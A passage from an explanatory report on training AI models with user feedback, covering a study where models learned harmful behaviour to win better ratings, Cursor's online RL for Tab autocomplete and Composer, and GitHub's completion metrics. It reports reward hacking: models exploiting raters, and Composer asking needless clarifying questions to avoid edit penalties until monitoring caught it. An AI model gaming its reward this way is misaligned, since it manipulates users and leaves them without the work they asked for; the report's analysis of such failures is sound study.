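No real people took part, and some of the situations were artificial. The booking tool never worked, and the advice conversations assumed that people who took the harmful action would have a good experience and give higher ratings afterwards. The researchers say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. Several Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour, so it isn't limited to one small model.

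The researchers think paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the policy usually has no information about who will rate its output. It can learn what pleases raters in general, but not what pleases one particular person. A chatbot that remembers its users has much more information about the person rating it.

### Accepted and rejected code

Some products can learn from what users do with a text, without asking them to rate it. Kreutzer and colleagues suggested in 2020 that copying or sharing an output unchanged could count as a positive signal and correcting it as a negative one. Code editors are well suited to this because programmers often accept or ignore suggestions as they work.

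Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the code editor Cursor trains its autocomplete model. The model predicts a programmer's next change, and pressing the Tab key accepts it. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

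$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The policy therefore does best by making a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

Cursor updates the policy with the ordinary policy gradient, which requires outputs from the current version. The company therefore releases a new version, collects users' responses and trains again every 1.5 to 2 hours. The system handles over 400 million requests a day. Nearly every suggestion shown gets a response, so this signal largely avoids the bias that arises when only a few users choose to rate.

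The company reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If users had accepted 300 of 1,000 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 303 of 790 from the new one, and the number of rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to 487. This helps anyone who finds bad suggestions distracting, but the improvement comes mostly from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected.

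Acceptance is an imperfect sign of quality. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, focusing heavily on acceptance rates could favour many short, simple suggestions in Copilot. GitHub therefore began to optimise for other measures too, including the number of accepted characters that remain in the code, which it reported had risen by 20%. Text that remains after later editing is better evidence of quality than acceptance alone, but it takes longer to collect.

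A rejection can be ambiguous as well. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of Cursor's method that records a rejection if the user hasn't pressed Tab to accept a suggestion within 10 seconds. Someone who spends 11 seconds checking a long suggestion before accepting it would count as rejecting it.

By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. Each cycle took about five hours. Cursor reports that in a live test, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The company describes the reward as noisy and says training needs large batches to make progress, as theory predicts for random noise.

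Composer also learned to avoid penalties for unwanted edits by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits (AI Beat, 2026). Suppose users want 60% of its edits, and a wanted edit earns 1 point while an unwanted edit loses 2. An edit then earns −0.2 on average, so the model scores higher by asking a question, which earns 0.

The reward for autocomplete also favors showing nothing over making a suggestion that will probably fail, and showing nothing is often what the programmer wants. But when Composer responds to a request for a change with a question, the user has to answer it before any work gets done, and the reward didn't account for that delay. The rate of edits fell sharply before Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and adjusted the reward.
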